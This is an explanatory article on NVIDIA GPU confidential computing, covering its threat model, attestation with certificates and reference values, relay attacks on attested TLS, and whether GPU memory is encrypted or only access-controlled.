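# What GPU confidential computing protects and what it leaks

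## What a confidential GPU is and whom it is meant to keep out

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware and firmware features that let a customer run programs on a graphics processor (GPU) in someone else's server without the server's owner being able to read or alter the work. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can usually read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor or system that an outsider can verify before sending it anything secret. CPU makers built TEEs first, and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, later extended the idea to the GPU, where AI models do most of their arithmetic.

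A company that sells access to a language model it has trained might run the model on a server with GPUs rented from a cloud provider. The model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that produce its answers, are the company's main asset, and anyone who copied them would have the model. Its users type in prompts containing medical notes, contracts or unreleased source code. The company and its users therefore both worry about the host, which is everything on that server outside the protected parts: the operating system, the administrators, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines.

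Without protection, the host can read nearly everything. The prompts, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache (the model's working record of a conversation so far) all sit unencrypted in the server's memory and on the connections between its chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Administrators on an ordinary server can also read and change the GPU's control registers and memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's system (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). An administrator with that access could steal the weights or quietly alter them.

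### The protected virtual machine and the device outside it

Protection begins on the CPU with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each CVM has its own temporary key, which the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt data written to the memory chips and decrypt data read back. The hypervisor still starts and stops the CVM, but it never holds the key.

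An older Intel design, SGX, protects a single process, so developers must split an application into trusted and untrusted parts. Wang and Oswald's (2024) survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, contrasts such process-based designs with those that protect a whole virtual machine. Protecting the whole virtual machine is far more convenient for a company serving a language model, because the operating system, GPU driver and serving software can run inside it unchanged. But all of that software then belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components in which a single flaw can undo the protection.

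NVIDIA's GPUs can run confidentially only alongside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. For AMD CPUs, it recommends SEV-SNP because it also guards against memory tampering. But protecting only the CPU leaves the weights and the KV cache exposed once computation moves to the GPU, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes.

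A GPU is hard to combine with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) because it is a separate device outside the CPU. It connects over PCIe, the standard link for add-on hardware, and normally uses direct memory access to read and write the server's memory without involving the CPU. The CVM's security design assumes that an attacker might control any device, including a network card, disk or GPU, so devices can access only the memory pages that the CVM has marked as shared. If a device bypassed this restriction and read private pages directly from the memory chips, it would get ciphertext and have no key to decrypt it.

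For disks and network cards there is an easy way round. The CVM encrypts the data, puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer (ordinary memory that the host can read) and lets the device carry it off. The device never needs to understand what it carries. A GPU does, because it has to compute on the data, and Gu and colleagues stress that code and data must therefore end up as plaintext in the GPU's own memory. So the GPU needs keys of its own. At start-up the driver inside the CVM and the GPU agree on a set of session keys, temporary secrets that each protect one kind of traffic. A user's prompt then travels like this:

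1. Software in the CVM encrypts the prompt and places the ciphertext in the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.
2. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by direct memory access.
3. The GPU checks that nobody has changed it, then decrypts it into the compute protected region, the large part of GPU memory that the host cannot read.
4. The model computes its answer there, and the GPU encrypts the answer before it leaves by the same route.

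The weights take this path too when the company loads the model. Once inside, they lie unencrypted behind access controls.

Three kinds of unit on the GPU handle confidential computing. The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a controller that carries out management requests from the driver and handles the GPU's side of the key negotiation. SEC2 is a security controller that checks signatures and decrypts incoming data but cannot encrypt; it also wipes protected memory after a program finishes with it. The copy engines move bulk data, encrypting whatever leaves the protected region and decrypting whatever enters. NVIDIA has published little about these units, so Gu and colleagues pieced together their roles from patents, the open parts of the driver and the traffic between components, and could only infer some points. According to NVIDIA's patents, for instance, SEC2 switches the GPU into confidential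 mode, but according to a talk by NVIDIA staff, a different controller does.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model describes what a system's designers assume an attacker can do. In the threat model for confidential GPUs, according to Gu and colleagues, the attacker can control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and can read the host's memory. The attacker can also record and change PCIe traffic, install different firmware on the GPU, reassign it from one CVM to another, or remove it from the machine. A cloud provider's technicians do most of these things as routine maintenance.

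The attacker may also use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to administer a server remotely. It has its own network connection and can normally reach almost every component. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat it as a serious danger. They write that in confidential mode, the GPU closes every management path that leads to a tenant's data and leaves only basic information about the card's health available. The GPU also shuts off the debugging port that engineers use to inspect a chip from outside.

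NVIDIA's white paper sorts threats into two lists. The table shows both, with an example of how each threat could apply to the company and its rented server.

| Threat | In scope? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Yes | A hijacked hypervisor tries to read GPU memory |
| Basic physical attacks | Yes | A technician fits a recording device to the PCIe connection |
| Software rollback | Yes | The provider reinstalls old firmware that has a known flaw |
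| Cryptographic attacks | Yes | Someone tries to recover prompts from recorded ciphertext |
| Data rollback and replay | Yes | The host records an encrypted message and sends it again later |
| Sophisticated physical attacks | No | A laboratory opens the chip package and probes the wiring |
| Denial of service | No | The provider cuts the power or the network |

"In scope" means only that NVIDIA set out to stop the attack. Whether it succeeds is a matter for testing.

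The line between basic and sophisticated physical attacks deserves a buyer's closest attention. For basic attacks, NVIDIA's stated goal is that someone using an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to record what passes, should learn nothing from PCIe or from the DDR bus that links the CPU to its memory. The DDR protection depends on encryption by Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA can't repair it if it fails. As an example of a sophisticated attack, Gu and colleagues cite stripping a chip's packaging to probe its internal wiring, or the memory stacked beside the processor in the same package. They consider such attacks hard and likely to destroy the chip. That is a reasonable deterrent against a curious administrator, but a weaker one against a state that wants the weights of a leading model, because a state could afford to ruin many GPUs.

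The customer still has to trust NVIDIA, whose firmware runs on the GPU, and the CPU maker. Wang and Oswald count this reliance on manufacturers among the disadvantages of TEEs compared with purely cryptographic methods, along with the difficulty of rigorously proving their security. The customer also has to trust the software in the CVM, which handles the secrets before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the CVM therefore doesn't need to attack the GPU.

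A confidential GPU keeps out the cloud provider, but it does not by itself keep out the company in the example. The company's serving software reads users' prompts unencrypted inside the CVM and could store them or send them elsewhere. To be assured that it does neither, users need evidence of exactly which software the company is running.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

In its white paper, NVIDIA promises customers confidentiality and integrity against the host for "all application code and data in the VM instance". Confidentiality means that the host cannot read the code and data, and integrity means that it cannot tamper with them undetected. NVIDIA does not promise availability, which means that the service stays up. The code includes the serving software and the programs it sends to the GPU. The data includes prompts, answers and model weights. NVIDIA's product page,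 *Confidential AI Solutions*, explicitly lists the weights as protected.

Integrity is the easier of the two to overlook. Without it, the provider could edit an answer on its way to the user, or corrupt the weights so that the model misbehaved on certain topics. But integrity does not ensure that an output is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can guarantee that the report came from the named website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a model that gives bad medical advice will still give it in confidential mode.

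Confidential computing does not guarantee availability to the customer, because no software can stop the owner of a building from switching off the electricity. The design does ensure that cutting the power reveals no secrets, since the hypervisor cannot reach the slots that hold the keys and the GPU destroys its keys when it resets. NVIDIA does make a promise about availability to the cloud provider, which is that a hostile customer should not be able to crash the host or leave the GPU unusable for the next customer.

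A further property is hiding how much work is going on and when, which encryption alone does not do. A host that cannot read a message in the staging buffer can still see when it arrived and roughly how large it was. From this, the cloud provider might count requests, learn when the company's customers are busiest, or estimate the length of an answer. Preventing this takes other measures, such as padding every message to one size or sending at a fixed rate, which reduce speed. None of the goals in NVIDIA's white paper covers this property in general, though NVIDIA does block one source of such clues by disabling the GPU's performance counters, which record activity inside the chip. In the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the researchers conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

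### From research designs to products

Researchers proposed confidential GPUs several years before anyone could buy one. Graviton (2018) proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, which accepts work from the driver. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, Graviton had to be evaluated by emulation because NVIDIA's closed hardware could not be altered, while HIX did not defend against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Later projects required no new hardware. Honeycomb (2023), for example, analysed GPU programs and loaded only those that passed its checks.

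NVIDIA first tried a partial version of confidential computing on its Ampere generation of GPUs, adapting a locked area of memory that already existed for playing copy-protected films. This version kept data confidential but not code, and protected the integrity of neither. The full design arrived with the next generation, Hopper, whose main product is the H100. NVIDIA opened the feature for early access in the summer of 2023. In *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, McDowell (2024) dates its general release to the last week of April 2024 and calls the H100 the first GPU with such capabilities. The Blackwell generation followed, with encryption on the direct links between GPUs and support for encrypting the PCIe link itself. NVIDIA counts its newest generation, Rubin, as the third to support confidential computing.

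Not every product in a supported GPU generation offers confidential computing. Among Blackwell products, NVIDIA names the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300. The DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with a Blackwell chip, lacks the feature, as a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms. Support also depends on the software. For programs packaged in containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, and allows several GPUs at once only on the first three.

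The largest recent extension came on 21 October 2026. According to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), NVIDIA added the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, and two eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 CPUs. It also launched Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model developer takes over a dedicated server and manages its software, with no virtual machines from the provider. According to NVIDIA's product page, the protection also covers the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form a single protected domain.

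The number of cloud providers offering confidential GPUs has grown quickly. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had confidential H100s in production, and that no provider offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode. By October 2026, the Sina report said Google was extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 NVL72, and listed Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as also supporting confidential deployments. Google's confidential H100 offering runs on its A3 machines and pairs the GPU with Intel TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

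Renting a GPU that supports confidential computing does not guarantee that confidential mode is on. Amazon began renting out Vera Rubin systems on 1 December 2026 (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*), but confidential mode also depends on the CPU, the firmware and the provider's configuration. The company in the example has to verify that the mode is on for the machine it has rented, and it cannot take the provider's word for it, because the provider is the party it wants to keep out.

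## Verifying that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode

The company gets the evidence it needs from attestation, in which the GPU signs a statement of its identity and firmware with a key that the host cannot read. A program called a verifier checks the statement. Until it accepts the statement, the company should hold back its weights and users should hold back their prompts. Gu and colleagues traced this procedure on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools.

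### Signed firmware and the first session

Verification starts with secure boot, before any customer is involved. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on firmware before running it, and each piece that passes then checks the next. On some boards a separate Microchip controller starts the chain. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small controller on the GPU, comes next, followed by the GSP and then SEC2.

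The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so it needs more care to load. The driver places a small loader and the main program in memory that the host can read and change. It then sends the FSP the loader's address, along with hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU and then checks it, and the loader does the same for the main program. Because each check follows the copy, a host that tampers with the images in shared memory can only make the boot fail. On Blackwell, SEC2 can take over the FSP's role, according to Gu and colleagues' reading of the driver code.

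Secure boot blocks forged firmware, but a remote customer learns nothing from it directly. The customer still has to find out which firmware version is running, because an old release with a known flaw may also carry a valid NVIDIA signature.

The driver and the GSP agree on their session keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. The driver sends requests, the GSP responds, and both derive the keys from the resulting shared master secret. The CVM now has an encrypted channel to a chip, but the customer has not yet verified the chip.

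### Five certificates and two keys

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, from NVIDIA's down to the individual GPU's, and uses the public key in each one to check the signature on the next.

| Certificate | Supplied by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point |
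| Model | Driver | Intermediate link |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs each GPU's identity certificate |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one particular GPU |
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the GPU's reports |

The substitution in the first row prevents a compromised driver from passing off a complete false certificate chain that ends in the attacker's own root certificate. The verifier also checks with NVIDIA's online status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

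The GPU holds the private keys for the last two certificates. NVIDIA burns the device identity key into the chip's fuses during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards. The GPU derives the attestation key at boot from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The identity key signs the attestation certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports.

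Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper for NVIDIA does not cover encryption and authentication algorithms. The choice of algorithm matters for long-lived secrets because a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, the most widely used public-key methods. An attacker could not forge certificates until such a computer existed, but a host could record an SPDM handshake and the traffic after it now, then decrypt both years later if the session relied on one of those methods. Before loading weights or medical notes that must stay secret for decades, the company should ask NVIDIA which public-key algorithms the session and the certificates use, and when post-quantum replacements will arrive.

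### The report and the reference values

With the certificates checked, the verifier asks the GPU for a report. It sends a nonce, a random number of 32 bytes that it has never used before, and the GPU includes the nonce in what it signs. A host that saved a good report last month cannot pass it off as today's. The verifier then works through the following steps:

1. It checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate, and the nonce against the one it sent.
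2. It reads the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card) from a block of metadata in the report.
3. It fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those two versions. They come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which have certificate chains of their own to check.
4. It compares the report's 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration, with the values that the files allow.
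5. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to ready, and it starts accepting work.

The last step is to run a command inside the CVM that sets the GPU to ready. CENSUS, a Greek security company, had to repeat this command after every reboot, and writes in its evaluation, *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), that the attestation report does not record the ready state. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a valid report whether anyone has set the GPU to ready, or whether they checked anything first.

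### Running the verifier locally or using NVIDIA's service

NVIDIA offers a verifier that runs inside the CVM and a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), that does the same checks elsewhere. A local verifier lets the company see every check and does not depend on NRAS being up. It still relies on NVIDIA for the reference files and revocation status, according to Intel, whose own verification service can use a local NVIDIA verifier.

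A local verdict is also hard to prove to anyone else, because a user outside the CVM who receives the message "GPU verified" has to trust the program that sent it. NRAS instead returns a token, a signed list of results that anyone can check. NVIDIA recommends this route in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* and runs the service in an attested enclave. The customer already relies on NVIDIA for the certificates and reference values, so using NRAS adds another piece of software that could be wrong but doesn't require trusting another company.

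During testing, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's Trust Authority, the CPU equivalent of NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), and reported it to Intel. Trust Authority takes a quote, the CPU's signed report, and returns a token with a verdict. CENSUS advises clients to compare the token's fields with the original quote, because a client that accepts the token alone is trusting a web service instead of the hardware. The same precaution makes sense with NRAS.

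### What a passing report leaves open

The largest omission from the GPU's measurements is the driver. One of the two reference files is named after the driver, and a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked what its measurements cover (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). According to CENSUS, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but these don't verify the driver itself. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware, obtain a passing report, and then interfere with the SPDM session or the encryption. Only the CPU's attestation can rule that out, and only if the CVM's measurements cover the disk or files from which the driver loads.

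The GPU's report also does not cover the serving software, the model, or the people with access to the CVM. Many companies run their servers with Kubernetes, a system for managing programs packaged in containers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running CVM and read its data. This does not change the GPU's firmware, so the GPU's report would still pass. In the paper's design, a key service releases secrets only to a program whose own hash it has checked, and the CVM's kernel blocks memory dumps.

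A match with the reference values shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware. If the release has a bug, every GPU running it will pass the check until NVIDIA revokes that release.

### Borrowing a report from another machine

A GPU's report alone doesn't tie the GPU to a particular CVM. A dishonest provider could run the company's service on server A, with an altered driver and a GPU whose confidential mode is off, and keep a genuine GPU in confidential mode on server B. When a user requests proof by sending a nonce, server A forwards it to server B, whose GPU signs a fresh report. Server A then passes that report to the user. The certificates are valid, and the nonce and all 64 records match, yet the user's prompt will go to the unprotected GPU on server A. The nonce proves that the report is new but doesn't show where the GPU is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes proxy attacks of this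 kind, which combine valid attestations from different machines to misrepresent the system the user is connected to.

To prevent this, the customer also needs evidence from the CPU. A CPU quote includes a 64-byte field, the report data, which the CVM can fill as it chooses. Putting a hash of the GPU's report there links the two documents. But a dishonest program could also hash a borrowed report, so the quote's measurements must show that the CVM is running an honest driver and verifier. An honest driver requests the report from the same GPU with which it has agreed session keys. Even if the host secretly reroutes the traffic to a different genuine GPU, the data reaches that GPU encrypted under keys that the host lacks. According to Intel's documentation, trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE.

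Schambach and colleagues build their system this way. The CVM's boot process measures a kernel module, which calls the driver to attest the GPU. The CVM then submits its own report and the GPU's to the key service, which runs in a separate TEE. The service issues a signing key only if both reports pass. The module uses that key to sign an attestation of the AI program, and the service releases the decryption keys only after checking the signature. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format, for Microsoft Azure, for a combined result covering a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs. The format's stated purpose is to prevent component substitution.

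*Proof of Cloud* links the CVM's evidence to that of a Trusted Platform Module, a component that records how a machine started, to try to show that all the evidence comes from one physical chassis. The infrastructure provider acts as a second root of trust, alongside the chip maker. This scheme would expose a reseller who lied about where a machine was running, but it protects less against the provider, which vouches for half of the evidence.

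### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

In April 2025, CENSUS tried to combine the two kinds of attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100s. Intel's Trust Authority had a method for combining them, but compatibility problems kept it from working on Google Cloud, so CENSUS chained the two procedures by hand.

The client first sent a nonce. A server program inside the CVM created a key pair and a certificate, then obtained a CPU quote whose report data contained the nonce and the certificate's hash. The client checked Intel's signature and compared the measurements with known values. It then connected over HTTPS, confirmed that the server presented the same certificate, and asked for GPU attestation. The server checked that confidential mode was on, developer mode was off and the GPU was ready, ran the attestation with a new nonce, and returned NVIDIA's token.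 The client uploaded its workload only after checking the token.

This works, but the certificate is the only link between the two halves. If its private key leaks from the CVM, someone else can answer the second request. The server also chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to rely on the CPU measurements of the server program to know that the GPU's report was fresh. In a stricter version, the client would choose both nonces.

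The CPU half also could not be fully verified. CENSUS could precompute one of the boot measurements exactly, and could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware with a tool from Google. But Google did not publish the firmware's source code, so a match showed which firmware was running but little about what it did. Outsiders also could not rebuild Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, to confirm its hash, so CENSUS had to treat that value as a black box.

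Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* now documents GPU attestation for the driver, the device or both. It also warns that attestation may fail with a mismatch at measurement index 9, a fault that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. Google's CPU verification service accepts only AMD SEV machines, but its confidential H100s run on machines with Intel TDX, so customers using them need Intel's service or their own verifier to check the CPU. Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority service also covers GPU evidence. A company planning to use the combined method on Google Cloud should test it on the exact machine type it will rent, since CENSUS's failure came from combining the two companies' systems.

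### Getting the user's connection to the right machine

Even if both reports are valid, the user's network connection might end somewhere else. Ordinary web connections use TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, which authenticates a server by its certificate and then encrypts the traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection, so the user knows what is running at the other end. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid TLS identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

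In 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and co-authors published two analyses of attested TLS, which press accounts such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) have tended to conflate. One, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), concerns diversion attacks, in which a connection meant for one server ends at another. It examines two protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the normal TLS certificate, so the client learns that the server runs the right software but no longer learns whose server it is. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), diversion becomes dangerous when it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with, and it proposes proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation as the remedy.

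The other analysis concerns relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from a machine other than the one it is talking to. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves their absence. They tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, and all seven failed. Four used a single item: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a key exported early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three used combinations.

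In the attack, identified as CVE-2026-33697, the attacker must first extract the CVM's temporary TLS private key, for example through physical access or a side channel (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-33697*). The attacker then intercepts the connection between the user and the CVM, forwards the user's nonce to the CVM, and receives genuine evidence naming the CVM's public key. With the matching private key, the attacker can complete the handshake with the user and read everything that follows. This is hard to fix because the server sends its evidence during the handshake, before the key that will encrypt the user's data exists.

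The need for a stolen key limits the attack considerably, though perhaps less than it seems. Sardar and colleagues note that an attacker might also guess the key if the CVM generated it from poor random numbers, and they cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could produce such numbers. They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion because two of the hardware attacks in the comparison, including TEE.fail, have no score.

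The affected vendors have mostly accepted the finding. Cocos AI, whose versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 were vulnerable, wrote in *TLS and TEEs* that the analysis also covered Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It later explained in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that it repaired the flaw in version 0.9.0 by tying the evidence to secrets exported from the TLS connection itself. Edgeless Systems published one advisory in July 2026 and a second, critical one in August. A third vendor, Privasys, moved attestation from during the handshake to just after it in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

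Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the flaw lies in one protocol construction, not in the hardware or attestation itself. He is right, but he works for Anjuna, a competitor that sells an alternative. In Anjuna's design, the customer attests the TEE first, gives it a secret, and builds the connection from that secret. This moves the problem earlier, because the channel that delivers the secret must also end inside the verified machine. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the traffic key exists and the evidence can refer to it. The company in the example should ask for this version.

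### Errors in practice

Many failures have dull causes. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists 44 messages from its checking tool and a further set of codes from NRAS. The commonest kinds look like this:

| Mistake or fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Unsupported driver or VBIOS, or developer mode left on | Measurements differ from the reference values at listed positions |
| Nonce of the wrong length | "Invalid Nonce Size" |
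| Report checked against a different request's nonce | Nonce mismatch; code 4010 from NRAS |
| Faulty driver installation | A number of certificates other than five |
| No network route to NVIDIA's services | A timeout, or a reference file that the verifier could not fetch |
| Revoked GPU certificate | Failed revocation check; code 5002 from NRAS |
| Known fault on Google Cloud | Mismatch at index 9 until the user stops the machine fully and restarts it |

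A mismatch is more suspicious than a timeout. If it persists in production mode with supported versions, NVIDIA advises operators to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes. An operator could get around the Google Cloud fault by setting the verifier to ignore index 9, but the verifier would then also miss a real change in whatever that record measures.

The worse mistakes produce no message. A verifier that checks only the signature will accept a report whose measurements are wrong, because a genuine GPU signs those too. A verifier that reuses a nonce will accept an old report. When NRAS hits an error, it returns a code and an empty set of results, and a carelessly written client may treat the absence of a reported failure as success. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields for secure boot, debugging and the nonce, and a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has put on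 hold. A client should check each of these as well as the overall verdict. The start-up script also needs checking, because if it sets the GPU to ready before the verifier has finished, the model may already be running when the verdict arrives.

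## Checking how GPU memory is protected: access control, not encryption

Once the attestation report passes, the company can load its weights into the compute protected region. The weights, the users' prompts and the KV cache are all unencrypted there. On data-centre GPUs such as the H100, only access control protects them. The hardware blocks outside requests to access the region.

Someone who gets past an access control can read everything behind it. If the memory were encrypted, they would also need the key to get anything useful from a copy.

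### Barriers around the protected region

A host normally accesses a GPU through address ranges called BARs, named after the Base Address Registers that define them. Reading an address in one of these ranges returns the contents of the GPU's memory or of one of its registers, which are small storage cells that hold settings and status. BAR0 is the range for the registers.

Confidential mode uses a PCIe firewall to restrict access to the GPU. One part, which NVIDIA calls the BAR0 Decoupler, hides most registers but leaves some open so that the provider can still manage the card. Asad and Grunseid, for example, set confidential mode through a BAR0 register in their speed tests. A hostile host could try to switch the mode off the same way while the company's weights are in memory. It should gain nothing, because the new setting takes effect only at the next reset, according to Gu and colleagues.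 The reset also wipes the GPU's memory, according to NVIDIA's patents. That wipe is essential if the memory holds plaintext, though deleting the key would be enough if the memory were encrypted.

The firewall also closes the windows into the compute protected region, even to the company's own driver. In confidential mode, the driver can't reach the region through the BAR2 window, so it has to send a request to the GSP, which moves the data in encrypted form through a staging buffer.

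The GPU also restricts its own compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic and need the plaintext. If they could write to unprotected memory, a faulty or malicious program could copy a prompt to where the host can read it. So once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the GPU blocks it from all other memory and raises a fault if it tries to access any. Data can then leave only through a copy engine, which encrypts whatever it carries out. Gu and colleagues had to infer this rule, among other points.

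### What the register scan shows

To find out how much the BAR0 Decoupler hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a hostile host. It read the whole 16 MB BAR0 window of an H100 four bytes at a time, once in normal mode and once in confidential mode. Each pass took 4,194,304 reads.

| Response to a read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
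| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In normal mode, the scan read values from about 333,000 fields. Confidential mode cut that number by more than 99%, so the firewall on this machine hid nearly everything the host could otherwise have read through BAR0.

It can't prove that the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless. NVIDIA publishes no documentation for its control registers, and only a few of them appear in its open driver code and tools. A field could hold a temperature reading, which would be of little use to the host, or a counter that rises with every batch of requests, which would let the host track how busy the company's customers are. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the provider needs them.

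A zero is also ambiguous in confidential mode. It may mean that the firewall has hidden a register, that no register exists at that address, or that the register really contains zero. This ambiguity stops attackers from mapping the chip and auditors from confirming which registers the firewall covers.

The program also only read registers. A register that returns zero might still accept writes, and a host would change a setting by writing to it. Scanning BAR0 doesn't test the windows that lead to memory either. The evidence that those windows are closed is that the driver goes through the GSP instead of using them.

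A company with its own H100 could learn more by scanning the GPU once while it is idle and again while it serves a model, then checking which values changed. On a rented server, the company would need the provider's cooperation, because the scan has to run on the host.

### Whether the memory is encrypted

Published accounts disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that Intel TDX and confidential mode keep the weights "encrypted and integrity-protected the entire time", including in GPU memory. But their list of the boundaries that confidential computing encrypts on their B200 server includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, not the GPU's memory. They measured speed and assumed the security, so their statement is weak evidence that GPU memory is encrypted.

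NVIDIA's own documents are more precise. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper describes a GPU that encrypts or decrypts data as it moves it between staging buffers and its "internal protected storage", so data that enters the GPU ends up decrypted. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) have an entry for each of its single-GPU confidential products. The entries for Hopper and the B200 mention encrypted transfers but not encrypted memory. The entry for the RTX PRO 6000 adds: "Transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted."

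So GPU memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000 but not on the H100, where Gu and colleagues also found that code and data must end up as plaintext. The evidence for the B200 and B300 is weaker, consisting of the missing line in the release notes and some speed measurements.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, made those measurements on a B300 with confidential mode off and on:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | On divided by off |
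|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 1,573.70 trillion operations per second | 1,569.81 | 0.998 |
| 96,000 multiplications in a chain | 7,029.49 ms | 7,037.80 ms | 1.0012 |
| Accessing 1 GiB of memory | 3,156.06 GB/s | 2,879.09 GB/s | 0.912 |

The middle row measures time, so its ratio above 1 means a slowdown of about 0.1%. Yin and Wang interpret the results as confirming Gu and colleagues' account that the memory is "firewalled, not encrypted".

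The results fit that account but are not enough to establish it on their own. A single large multiplication barely tests the memory. The arithmetic takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while moving the three matrices once at the measured memory speed takes about 0.13 milliseconds, so the memory could be several times slower without changing the result much. The chain is a better test because it works through 6.4 GB of weights, far more than the chip's caches can hold. A cipher could explain the loss of almost 9% in the memory test, but so could other things. All three figures come from single runs.

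Yin and Wang also report that memory speed held up on the RTX PRO 6000, where NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic to memory. Evidently, a fast enough cipher can have almost no measurable effect in tests like these. A buyer who wants certainty about a B200 or B300 should get a written statement from NVIDIA rather than rely on benchmarks.

### The case for access control

The usual argument for leaving GPU memory unencrypted is speed. A language model reads its weights from memory to compute each piece of an answer. Data-centre GPUs keep those weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, argue that encrypting HBM would slow every access prohibitively.

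"Prohibitively" looks too strong, given that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its memory traffic. HBM carries several times as much data per second, so its encryption hardware would have to be faster. But if encryption slowed HBM by the same 9% that the B300 lost in the memory test, reading 100 GB of weights at the speeds in that test would take about 35 milliseconds instead of 32. Some customers would gladly accept that delay to protect a valuable model.

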